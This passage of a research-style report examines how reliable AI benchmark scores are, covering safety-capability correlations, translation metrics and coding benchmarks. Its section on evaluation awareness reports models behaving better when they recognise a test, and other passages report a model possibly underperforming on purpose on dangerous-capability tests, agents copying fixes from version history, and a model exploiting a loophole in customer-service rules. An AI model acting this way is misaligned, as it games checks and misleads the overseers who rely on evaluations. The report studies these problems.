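For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA behaved like two more capability tests. On sycophancy, by contrast, more capable models did worse because they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

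Re-scoring old answers with a different measure of calibration could produce a very different ranking of models. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy when measured by the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, but a 20.1% correlation when measured by a statistic that measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy.

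A benchmark can correlate highly with general capability and still be relevant to safety. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents, and a medical adviser that makes fewer mistakes is safer for patients whatever the reason. The old scores can still support a claim about how a model behaves, but they are poor evidence that the developer's safety work caused the improvement. The size of the correlations also depends on which models were tested. The 26 models ranged from a chat model with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of early 2024, and a spread in ability that wide tends to push correlations up.

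In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) later ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When they added newer models, the correlation moved to −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and to +0.34 for resisting jailbreaks. General capability therefore doesn't explain these safety scores consistently, although knowledge tests may miss the skills an agent needs.

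Correlations between safety benchmarks can be misleading when few models are tested. Wang and colleagues found what looked like a trade-off between two of the benchmarks on seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 on 18 models. They also found that the benchmarks can't replace one another. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score of the 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It had the worst score on one measure from R-Judge, which asks a model to tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones, because it called nearly all the safe records unsafe.

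Some of Llama's success on AgentHarm may come from incompetence, since the benchmark counts a harmful task as safe if the agent tried it and failed. R-Judge's main statistic, F1, gives a program that always answers "unsafe" a score of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe records. With 52.7% unsafe, that is 0.69, which beats five of the 21 real models. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the same program 0.5, no better than guessing. Evaluators who saved each verdict can switch to balanced accuracy without running anything again.

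### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes it is taking a test. If the model behaves better as a result, its safety score overstates how safely it behaves outside tests. Since 2025, researchers have measured evaluation awareness by asking models directly, reading what they write, and examining their internal activity.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models whether transcripts of conversations came from tests or from real use. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Of the 37 models, 24 beat chance, but most of those with up to two billion parameters did not. Training a model to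 follow instructions made more difference than making it ten times larger.

Some of this success came from recognising the format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which test-like formatting no longer indicated the purpose, the best result fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

Models seldom write that they think they are being tested, but their internal activity may still reflect it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal activity of six open models on pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. It then used each model's average difference to sort real conversations from benchmark questions, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet an AI judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies, and the internal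 signal hardly predicted which replies would contain one. Format may also have helped with the sorting, because real conversations look quite different from benchmark questions.

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests from HarmBench with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. On this measure the models were safer when told that the situation was real, although Nayan and colleagues describe test scores as an optimistic upper bound on safety. But telling a model that a situation is real isn't the same as real use, and it may only have reminded the models of the stakes. Describing the request as hypothetical made some models much less safe, raising one model's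 compliance by 30 points.

Developers have begun to adjust their tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a section on evaluation awareness, tests by two outside bodies, and a step called realism filtering, presumably meant to remove scenarios that look staged. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic went further and repeated its audits with the model's internal representation of being in a test suppressed. The result, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, was "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and little change elsewhere.

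Anthropic offers two readings of that result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggested. Or asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots misuse, in real life as well as in tests, so suppressing the thought makes it worse at spotting misuse. Mowshowitz comments that it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right. In the system card, Anthropic still describes Opus 4.6 as "a well-aligned model", and a modest increase is compatible with that. The same kind of suppression reportedly caused a sharper rise in deceptive behaviour in a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result for Opus 4.6 may not hold for its successors.

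Heidari and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment. The model had mentioned so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

How much doubt this casts on an old score can be estimated roughly. Let r be the share of test cases that the model recognises, v its rate of misbehaviour on those, and u its rate on the rest. The measured rate is then

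m = rv + (1 − r)u

In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so v is 0 and u is m/(1 − r). With a measured rate of 2%, the true rate when the model doesn't recognise a test is at most 4% if it recognises half the cases, and at most 20% if it recognises nine in ten. An old score therefore keeps much of its value unless recognition is very common. But nobody knows r. The share of replies that mention a test probably underestimates r, and an AUROC doesn't measure the share of cases recognised.

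Comparisons between old and new models are more doubtful. Suppose two models misbehave 4% of the time when they don't recognise a test and never when they do. If the older one recognises 10% of test cases and the newer one 60%, their measured rates are 3.6% and 1.6%, and the newer model looks more than twice as safe. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures and also that it mentioned being in a test significantly more often. Some of the improvement could come from recognising more tests, but how much can't be determined from the announcement.

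Models' ability to recognise tests has made recent good-behaviour scores less certain. It is a weaker reason to re-examine scores from before 2025, because small, old models were poor at recognising tests. An informal post about a recent model, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness and was therefore too confident in some verdicts, but it does not conclude that the model is unsafe.

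### Failing to find a dangerous capability

Developers also test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help to make a weapon, and sometimes report that it can't. That finding depends on elicitation, which is how hard the testers tried to draw the capability out, because a failure shows only that one set of prompts, tools and attempts didn't produce it. A single genuine success is enough to show that the capability exists.

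Test results depend heavily on the number of attempts. If a model fails 50 times out of 50, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. If the true rate is 1%, 50 attempts would all fail about 60% of the time, but 500 attempts would almost certainly include at least one success. Missing that success matters when a task needs to succeed only once, such as breaking into a computer system.

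Better tools can change the result even more, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. That benchmark doesn't measure a dangerous skill, but if a policy had set a danger threshold at 75% on it, the choice of harness would have determined whether the model crossed it. Evaluation awareness could make scores even less reliable, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous skills might refuse to try or do badly on purpose.

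Old findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability are therefore easier to overturn than old findings that it has one. Whether to retest a model depends on whether people can still use it. A closed model can't do any more harm once its developer has withdrawn it, but a model with public weights remains available, and its users can give it tools that didn't exist when testers judged it safe.

Readers need to know what the testers did to judge such a finding. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of claims about AI capabilities in academic papers, follows the example of *Safetywashing* and proposes a standard for reporting the exact model version and elicitation method. The absence of a test can also be mistaken for a reassuring result. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

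### Which way corrections move scores

Developers have a reason to welcome corrections that raise their scores and resist those that lower them. If corrections tend to raise capability scores and lower safety scores, developers would have more reason to repair capability benchmarks than safety benchmarks.

Corrections raised scores on CORE-Bench, FrontierMath and the clinical test MedCalc-Bench, but stronger safety testing has lowered some published robustness figures. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 22 models refused every request when tested with a single jailbreak prompt, but none had a perfect score when they averaged results over three jailbreak prompts. Suppressing Opus 4.6's recognition that it was being tested also made its behaviour look somewhat worse.

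But there are counterexamples on both sides:

| Change | Type of score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger tests on SWE-bench Verified | Capability | Down |
| METR's repair of its curve fitting | Capability | Down for the strongest models |
| Failing agents that do nothing on airline tasks | Capability | Would go down |
| An AI judge in place of a keyword search on HarmBench | Safety | Same or up |

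The airline example comes from a study that Caban cites, in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in a booking test. The HarmBench example comes from Nayan and colleagues, who graded the same kind of replies with a keyword search and an AI judge. On the plain requests, both methods put compliance at about 18%. When the prompt stated that the situation was real, the keyword search gave 17.3% and the AI judge 12.2%, so the models looked safer under the better grader.

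The score a model gets for doing nothing explains these cases better than the division into capability and safety. On most mathematics and coding tests, a model that does nothing fails, so a faulty item usually lowers a good model's score. In the terms used earlier, q is low and the correction, b(p − q), is positive. On a refusal test, a model that does nothing passes. If an attack is too weak to work on any model, q is close to 1 and the correction is negative. The airline test measured capability, but a model could pass some of its tasks by doing nothing, so it behaved like a safety test. Safety graders can also be too strict, for example by marking a reply as harmful because it contains an alarming word. Correcting that error raises the score.

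Whether a new method raises or lowers scores also depends on where people look for faults. Because of how OpenAI chose problems for its SWE-bench Verified audit, it was bound to find mostly faults that had lowered scores. Researchers who study jailbreaks look for faults that had raised scores, since a new attack that fails on every model makes a less interesting paper. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often each kind of fault occurs.

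Developers don't always gain when a capability score rises, either. On a test of dangerous skills, a higher score can oblige a developer to add safeguards or delay a release. Even on an ordinary test, it may be unclear whether a correction is good news. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic's complaint that a customer-service benchmark marked the model down for finding an unexpected way to help a customer. The rules didn't allow the change the customer wanted, and Claude had found a loophole. Anthropic presented this as creative problem solving, but a company that wrote the rules to prevent such changes would probably want the failing grade to stand.

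## What published papers and model reports go on using

Machine translation papers provide the longest record of whether researchers adopt better methods. Since 2002, researchers in the field have mostly relied on one metric, BLEU, although critics have documented its weaknesses for most of that time.

### BLEU in machine translation

BLEU, which HELM Lite uses for its translation test, scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human translation. It lowers the score of output that is too short, because a system could otherwise score well by translating only the easy words.

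*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers that compared translation systems and were published between 2010 and 2020 at the main conferences on language technology. BLEU was reported in 98.8% of them, and the share hardly changed over the decade. In the same period, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that they claimed were better than BLEU, but 89% of these never appeared in a translation paper at those conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them.

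Across the whole period, 74.3% of papers used BLEU alone, with no other metric and no human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020 the share was 82.1%, so reliance on BLEU grew as more alternatives became available. This share is a better sign of resistance than the use of BLEU in general, because a paper can report BLEU alongside a better metric.

Relying on BLEU alone can lead to the wrong conclusion. In a 2020 contest for Japanese-to-English translation, the system NiuTrans had a BLEU score of 26.6, a statistically significant lead over the 25.5 of its nearest rival, Tohoku-AIP-NTT. But their scores on chrF, which compares sequences of characters instead of words, were almost equal (0.535 and 0.536), and human judges ranked Tohoku-AIP-NTT first.

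Statistical testing also declined. The share of papers that tested whether differences between scores could be due to chance peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Many authors judged a lead by its size instead. Marie and colleagues showed how misleading this can be by replacing one sentence of Tohoku-AIP-NTT's output with a single word repeated 10,000 times. The BLEU score dropped by 6.8 points, but the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

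Marie and colleagues suggest that researchers keep using BLEU to compare their results with earlier ones, or because they feel they know what a one-point gain means. Reviewers also ask for it. In a public collection of conference reviews, one reviewer was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported only METEOR, a different metric.

Comparison with earlier papers is often a poor reason to keep using BLEU, because the old scores aren't comparable. A BLEU score depends on how the software splits text into words and treats capitals and punctuation. Marie and colleagues raised one Chinese-to-English system's score from 36.6 to 39.5 by changing only this processing, and many papers would present a gain of that size as a clear improvement. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their results with scores copied from other papers. In those years, 38 papers (17.4%) used BLEU alone, copied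 scores without using the standard software, skipped statistical tests and compared systems that had used different data.

A copied score is also hard to re-evaluate later. Unless the old system's translations are available, nobody can score them with a new metric or test whether the difference between the old and new systems was due to chance.

### After the advice to stop

In December 2022, the organisers of an annual contest for translation metrics told researchers to stop using BLEU (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*). Professional translators marked the errors in each system's output, with a major error usually counting five times as much as a minor one, and the organisers checked which metrics agreed best with the translators. BLEU came last of the 13 metrics that use a reference translation. Neural metrics, which are models trained to predict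 human ratings, agreed best.

Some of the organisers had helped build the leading metrics. Ricardo Rei, for instance, was first author on the COMET papers, and a version of COMET came second. This overlap is a reason for some caution about the order of the top metrics, but much less about BLEU's place at the bottom. The human ratings also covered only three language pairs.

Metric developers had already moved away from matching words or characters, and for the first time since 2008, none of them entered a new metric based purely on it. Researchers who use metrics were slower to change. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2024) counted the metrics in 345 translation papers from two leading conferences between 2020 and 2023. BLEU appeared in 341 of them, again 98.8%, and COMET in 36. Fewer than a quarter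 used any neural metric. But only the 2023 papers came after the advice to stop using BLEU, and the study combines all four years into one total, so it can't show whether the advice had any effect.

SacreBLEU, a repair to BLEU, spread faster than BLEU's replacements. Released in 2018, it is software that calculates BLEU in a standard way and prints a code recording the settings. Of the 341 papers that used BLEU, 183 (54%) mentioned SacreBLEU. The comparison isn't quite fair, because COMET dates only from 2020, and some papers cite SacreBLEU without reporting the settings. Still, researchers may find it easier to accept a change that keeps the familiar name and scale.

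Cavalin and colleagues also give a good reason to keep BLEU for some languages. Neural metrics learn from examples and work for at most a few hundred languages. Almost 7,000 languages lack enough data to train even a translation system. For researchers working on these languages, BLEU or chrF may be the only automatic metric available. This probably explains the use of BLEU in a minority of the papers, because Marie and colleagues noticed that translation researchers tend to use the same language pairs.

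Cavalin and colleagues recommend calculating BLEU for each sentence and averaging the scores, instead of pooling the whole test set. To support this, they draw 1,000 random resamples from each test set and average the pooled BLEU of the resamples. That average should be close to the ordinary pooled score, but the two differ widely, with means of 0.43 and 0.29 across 492 system outputs. They also find that pooled scores from large test sets are hardly more reliable than scores from a single sentence. Both results would make sense if the software had mistakenly scored only one sentence, so researchers have some reason to wait for a second study before changing how they average.

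Translation papers may have relied less on BLEU since 2023. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, a thesis from January 2026, describes BLEU as the main metric of nearly all translation papers "until recently". It defends BLEU as a historical record and as a way to spot poor translations and large improvements. One thesis is weak evidence about a whole field, and this one doesn't measure the change.

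Research on image captioning, where models describe pictures, has moved in a similar direction. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2024) found 71 automatic metrics in 314 papers, but five have dominated since 2015, and four of these, including BLEU, work by matching words. The average number of metrics per paper rose to about 4.5 in 2019 and has since stayed between four and five. The share of word-matching metrics has fallen in recent years while the total per paper has held steady, so some authors have probably begun to replace old metrics with new ones rather than only adding more.

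These counts don't show why an author kept BLEU. The author may have wanted to compare results with a paper from 2015, a reviewer may have demanded it, or the author may never have heard of COMET. General ignorance is unlikely, at least among people who study evaluation. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation methods from 1981 to 2024 and lists the habitual use of metrics with known weaknesses among 22 recurring concerns. Nearly half of the papers it took from the field's main archive dealt with metrics. Individual authors may still not know this literature. Reporting BLEU next to a neural metric at least suggests that an author wanted comparability, but reporting BLEU alone is consistent with all three explanations.

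### Wrong ROUGE scores that stayed in print

BLEU scores can be misleading even when the software works properly. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, also counts matching words, but it usually measures how much of a reference summary appears in the machine's version. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) reviewed more than two thousand papers that used ROUGE and found that many relied on defective software that produced incorrect scores. Few papers named their software, so readers usually can't tell which scores are affected.

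Even software without defects can give different results. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing about related research, reports that swapping one ROUGE package for another raised scores by about three points. Only one of the packages reduced words to their stems before comparing them, so that "walked" and "walking" would match.

If a paper scores all its models with the same package, such an error may well leave its ranking unchanged. Comparisons between papers are much less reliable, and a reader who doesn't know which packages were used shouldn't rely on a gap of three points or less. Recalculating the old scores would require the old summaries.

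Correcting old ROUGE scores might not be worth the trouble. *References Matter* (2025) shows that rankings based on ROUGE depend strongly on which reference summary the evaluator uses. Changing the reference often shifted scores by more than the differences among leading models. Metrics that compare meaning gave more stable rankings, so applying one of them to the saved summaries would be a more useful way to check an old claim that one summariser narrowly beat another.

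### Benchmarks for language models

The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues covers papers from 2018 to 2024, so it is a better guide to language models than the translation counts. Press reports describe its best-known figure in two ways. The Decoder reports that 16% of the benchmarks use statistical tests to compare models. Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* describes the same 16% as having "any measure of uncertainty or statistical testing", which would also include a paper that printed error bars but ran no tests. On either reading, at least 84% of the benchmarks had no statistical test.

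Statistical significance tests are not a new standard; a common one for comparing translation systems dates from 2004. When a paper doesn't report the standard error, readers can still calculate it for many benchmarks from the score and the number of items.

But the way developers choose items limits how much statistics can help. According to The Decoder, about 39% of the benchmarks in the review used whatever data was easiest to get for at least some of their items, and 12% did so for all of them. Error bars calculated from such items would be too narrow for any claim about the wider skill the benchmark is meant to test.

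Grading methods have also changed slowly. More than 80% of the benchmarks score answers by exact match, the method that rejected "$7.00" in GSM8K, while 17% use an AI model as a judge and 13% use people. The review covered papers that introduce benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether later users added better statistics or grading.

### Claims to be the state of the art

Papers often call a new method "state of the art", meaning the best so far. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) reports that the phrase often appears in more than 30% of paper abstracts at major AI conferences. Such a claim usually rests on the best average score over several tasks, and Oh examined whether that average was enough to support it.

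Oh used ten public leaderboards for language, images, video, speech, tables of data and time series, with results up to the end of 2025. On most of them, Oh took the 20 best models and compared every pair, which makes 190 pairs. The two time-series leaderboards had 14 models each. For every pair, Oh calculated the difference between the models on each task and put the model with the better average through three tests:

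- The average difference had to be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the differences across tasks.
- The model had to win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Its lead had to survive the removal of any 20% of the tasks, including its best ones.

As an example of what these tests detect, suppose model A beats model B by nine points on one task out of ten and loses by half a point on each of the other nine. A would rank above B because its average is 0.45 points higher. But A wins on only 10% of the tasks, and removing the task it won reverses the order. A's lead also fails the first test, since the average difference is only about 0.15 standard deviations.

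Oh's figures add up to 1,702 pairs of models, and in about 52% of them the better model failed at least one test. The rate varied a good deal between leaderboards. The last column gives the result of the Wilcoxon test, a conventional check on whether one model's advantage across the tasks could be due to chance.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Pairs failing at least one of Oh's tests | Pairs with a significant difference |
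|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (knowledge) | 57 | 39% | 75% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 44% | 49% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 46% | 9% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 54% | 36% |
| TSFM-Bench (time series, squared error) | 72 | 75% | 65% |

The speech results show that passing Oh's tests doesn't prove a lead is real. On Open ASR, 54% of the pairs passed all three tests, but only 9% showed a statistically significant difference, because eight datasets are too few to rule out chance for most pairs. On TSFM-Bench, many leads were statistically significant but still depended on a minority of the datasets.

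The results also depend on the choice of statistic. When TSFM-Bench scored the same models on the same data by absolute error instead of squared error, the share of pairs that failed a test fell from 75% to 62%. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one unusual dataset can determine the average.

Adding more tasks of the same kind didn't reduce failures. On HELM MMLU, Oh found similar failure rates with 7 to 57 subjects. Failures were most common among the ten best models, where most state-of-the-art claims are made. The first model led the second by only 0.07 percentage points.

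Oh compared pairs of models on leaderboards and didn't check whether any paper's claim held up, so the 48% of pairs that passed every test are not 48% of published claims. Most of the pairs also don't include the top model, so nobody would have called the winner the state of the art.

Oh doesn't ask authors to pass these tests. If they have shown only first place, Oh recommends that they write "ranks first on this benchmark" and also report the share of tasks won and the size of the lead relative to its variation across tasks. Oh thinks the new wording isn't enough alone, because readers may still take "ranks first" to mean better in general. If an old paper printed the score for each task, a reader can run all three tests in a few minutes and narrow the claim without running any model again.

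### What developers reported after the two withdrawals

Developers had two clear occasions to change which coding scores they report, when OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026 and when it withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro on 8 July. The evidence on how they responded covers only a few models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and none from Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers.

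In February, OpenAI followed its own advice and stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. For GPT-5.4 it reported 57.7% on SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic has published scores on both benchmarks. After OpenAI's withdrawal, it reported 93.9% on Verified for Claude Mythos Preview and argued that memorisation didn't explain the improvement. That argument addresses only one of OpenAI's two objections. The other is badly written tests, which a model can pass or fail without having memorised anything.

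The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that runs a public dashboard of AI results, also moved to SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a general shift among developers and attributes it to models approaching the ceiling of earlier benchmarks, without mentioning faulty tests. Developers have a reason of their own to leave a saturated benchmark, because a score near the top leaves little room to advertise improvement in the next model. The move from Verified to Pro is therefore only weak evidence that developers respond to audits.

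CAIS ran the models itself in a single harness, Terminus-2, which gives a model only a command line. This makes it possible to compare the developers' published figures with scores from equal conditions:

| Model | Developer's reported score | CAIS, same harness for all |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% |

GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by about four points on the reported scores but trails it by about six in the CAIS runs. With 731 tasks, each score has a standard error of nearly two points, so neither lead is very large relative to the error, but the change of order is hard to explain by chance alone. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, its score rose to 54.7%. A table of scores reported by different developers doesn't rank the models under equal conditions.

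CAIS also found agents copying the real fix from the internet or from the project's version history. Access to that history is the loophole that led Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark. CAIS ran the benchmark in a framework called Harbor, where it hid the history and blocked access to GitHub. It shared its patches but warns that Harbor's official version of the benchmark may still have the loophole. An old score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer described how it dealt with such copying.

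There is even less evidence from after 8 July, and it doesn't establish which companies dropped SWE-Bench Pro, kept it with a warning or kept it without one. None of these cases includes a corrected score for an older model. OpenAI's audit gives the share of broken tasks, which isn't enough to correct the 57.7% OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. If 30% of the tasks are broken, GPT-5.4's pass rate on the sound ones could be anywhere from 40% to 82%. For Opus 4.6, the reported 53.4% implies a range of 33% to 76%. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept the result for each task and both had OpenAI's list of broken tasks, they could replace these ranges with exact figures without running either model again.

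## What benchmark makers and users say about updating

Counts of published papers show that researchers keep using old metrics, but rarely show why. One team interviewed developers of safety benchmarks about keeping them up to date, and another interviewed users about what they do with benchmark scores. Both studies are small and rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour.

### Five developers of safety benchmarks

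*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with five people who had built or maintained safety benchmarks. The Carnegie Mellon University team spoke to each for about an hour between November 2025 and January 2026.

The interviewers mainly wanted to know what developers do when the world changes after they publish a benchmark. The interviewees knew this could make a benchmark less valid. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older set of harmful prompts wouldn't cover. But the interviewees worried more about leaked items, saturation, and developers who optimise for the test, even though the interviewers had tried to steer them away from these problems.

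Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. The others had made no changes since publication and had no plans to.

| Interviewee | Workplace | Subject | Updates the benchmark? | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Industry | Evaluation methods | Yes | Published prompts soon leak |
| P2 | Academia | Mental health | No | New data is hard to get |
| P3 | Industry | Bias and toxicity | No | No sign that anyone uses it |
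| P4 | Industry | Human well-being | No | None given separately |
| P5 | Industry | Range of human values | No | None given separately |

Li and colleagues also give a general explanation for why the four didn't update: the work takes too much time and money and brings too little reward.

P1 assumes that AI developers will soon train on any prompt he publishes, so he estimates an expiry date for each dataset and treats building benchmarks as recurring work. P3 had planned to keep improving his benchmark. He put it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether other developers had adopted it. P2 found even the first version of his benchmark hard to produce because clinicians struggled to agree on what counted as harm. He needed several training sessions and rounds of labelling to bring them closer to agreement. Updating the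 benchmark would presumably mean repeating much of that work.

The interviewees in industry didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They described internal tests that draw on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. P5 called this "a developing ecosystem which constantly adapts". Companies can evidently update a safety test quickly when their own decisions depend on it, so technical difficulty can't fully explain why public benchmarks are neglected. But internal tests are easier to change, because users steadily supply new data and no outsider needs to compare this year's result with last year's.

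Five interviews show very little about how common any of this is. Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media, so the five aren't a random sample of safety benchmark developers. Even if they were, the Wilson interval for the share who don't update would run from 38% to 96%. People may also describe their own work flatteringly, although that makes the four who admitted to doing no maintenance more believable.

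The study is also better evidence of neglect than of resistance. The interviewers asked about changes in the world, and the paper describes no case of a developer rejecting a better standard. Its main contribution is to identify reasons for not updating benchmarks, which a larger survey could test. Li and colleagues say that one of these reasons, the lack of any sign that people use a benchmark, had not appeared in earlier research on AI benchmarks.

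### What users do with the scores

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight in product development or investment, and three in policy. At least 16 were men, and Hardy and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not generalise.

All of the interviewees used benchmarks to compare models. A drop in a score could prompt a team to look for a bug, and a very poor score could end a project, but a good score was seldom enough to launch a product. One software developer had never seen anyone decide on a launch because of a benchmark, although a research scientist said he got nervous when colleagues proposed doing so. The study's tally suggests that scores matter somewhat more than this. It counts ten interview passages about decisions based directly on a benchmark result, 14 about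 decisions influenced by one, and two about results that made no difference. However, one interviewee could account for several of these passages.

Product teams have little reason to ask for corrected scores. A team that compares two versions of its own model can tolerate some broken items, because both versions are tested on the same ones. Teams that need to know how well a model will do a particular job often write their own tests, and one engineer said his company keeps its test data private to prevent leaks. These teams may think poorly of the public benchmarks (one interviewee called the questions in MMLU "awful"), but once they have a private test, they gain little by reporting problems to the makers.

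Li and colleagues suggest that the two studies describe two sides of the same problem. Users leave a benchmark without explaining why, and its makers, who get no feedback, stop maintaining it, which makes it less useful. This is plausible, but the interviews for the two studies were with different people and more than a year apart, and neither study shows that any of Hardy's users had abandoned a benchmark made by one of Li's developers.

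Researchers often stay with a benchmark because other people do. One PhD student said that anyone evaluating a language model would use MMLU and a few other well-known tests "because everyone uses them". Hardy and colleagues explain this with a theory that adoption of a new technology depends on whether people expect it to work well, how much effort it takes, whether people who matter to them think they should use it, and whether they have the necessary support. For users in product and policy, public benchmarks did badly only on whether people expected them to work well.

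A new standard may measure the construct better, but at first colleagues usually don't use it and existing software may not support it. If the theory is right, a correction should spread faster when it keeps the old name and works with the old software. SacreBLEU, the standardised version of BLEU, spread comparatively quickly in machine translation, which fits this prediction.

### Who gains from keeping or dropping a standard

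Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but write in their own names, reviewed about 100 critical studies of benchmarks from 2014 to 2024. They describe a gap between the interests of academics, who want to publish methods quickly, companies, which use scores to attract customers and investors, and regulators, who need to know what a model will do in practice. Established benchmarks also keep their position partly because people cite them. In one study cited in the review, only a small minority of 3,765 benchmarks came into wide use. Eriksson and colleagues found the studies by following citations from well-known critiques, so the review is a good guide to what critics argue but can't show how often each problem occurs.

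Paper authors probably have the best-documented incentive to resist stricter standards. A research team leader told Hardy and colleagues that a paper whose method "doesn't beat the benchmark" won't get published. Oh, who studied state-of-the-art claims, argues that authors who describe their results cautiously lose out to bolder ones, and that conferences don't penalise exaggerated claims. An author who adopts stricter standards alone would therefore be at a disadvantage. Oh's argument is based on general knowledge of the field, not on measurement. A direct test would compare acceptance rates for cautious and bold versions of the same paper.

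Maintainers have little to gain from repairs. A PhD student told Hardy and colleagues that conferences tend to reject papers that offer a new benchmark without a new method, so building one brings a student no return. Correcting an existing benchmark probably brings none either, though that is an inference. The common belief that maintainers lack funding is also an inference. Developers interviewed by Li and colleagues complained about time and resources, but the paper gives no budgets. Some maintainers make repairs anyway, including Epoch AI with FrontierMath and the makers of the clinical test MedCalc-Bench.

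One person audited all of SWE-Bench Pro and reported that 15% to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable. The auditor raised the problem on the project's public code page and reports getting no reply. One unanswered message doesn't show that the maintainers were protecting their benchmark, since they may have been short of time, missed the message or disagreed with it.

Companies advertise with benchmark scores, so they may have a reason to defend standards on which they do well. A venture capitalist in Hardy's study said that public benchmarking "has become like propaganda". But neither interview study describes a developer rejecting a better standard to protect its published scores. A developer can also have a reason to want a low score. Eriksson and colleagues discuss sandbagging, in which a developer deliberately understates what a model can do, for instance to avoid regulation. On a test of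 dangerous capabilities, such a developer would prefer an old, weak test to a new one that brings out more of the model's ability.

If a company leads on a standard, its rivals could gain when that standard falls out of use. This is the most speculative of the incentives. The best-known accusation of this kind concerns OpenAI.

### Did OpenAI have a motive?

When OpenAI withdrew support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggested "a possible strategic angle". A contaminated benchmark can make rivals, especially open-source models, look better than they are, so OpenAI might benefit from its removal. The article gives no evidence that this was the reason. It also misreports the audit by applying the 59.4% figure to the whole benchmark, when it covers only the audited problems.

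One piece of evidence supports the suggestion. OpenAI reported a higher score for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it recommended, than Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher when CAIS ran both models in the same harness, and a lead on the replacement doesn't show why OpenAI chose it.

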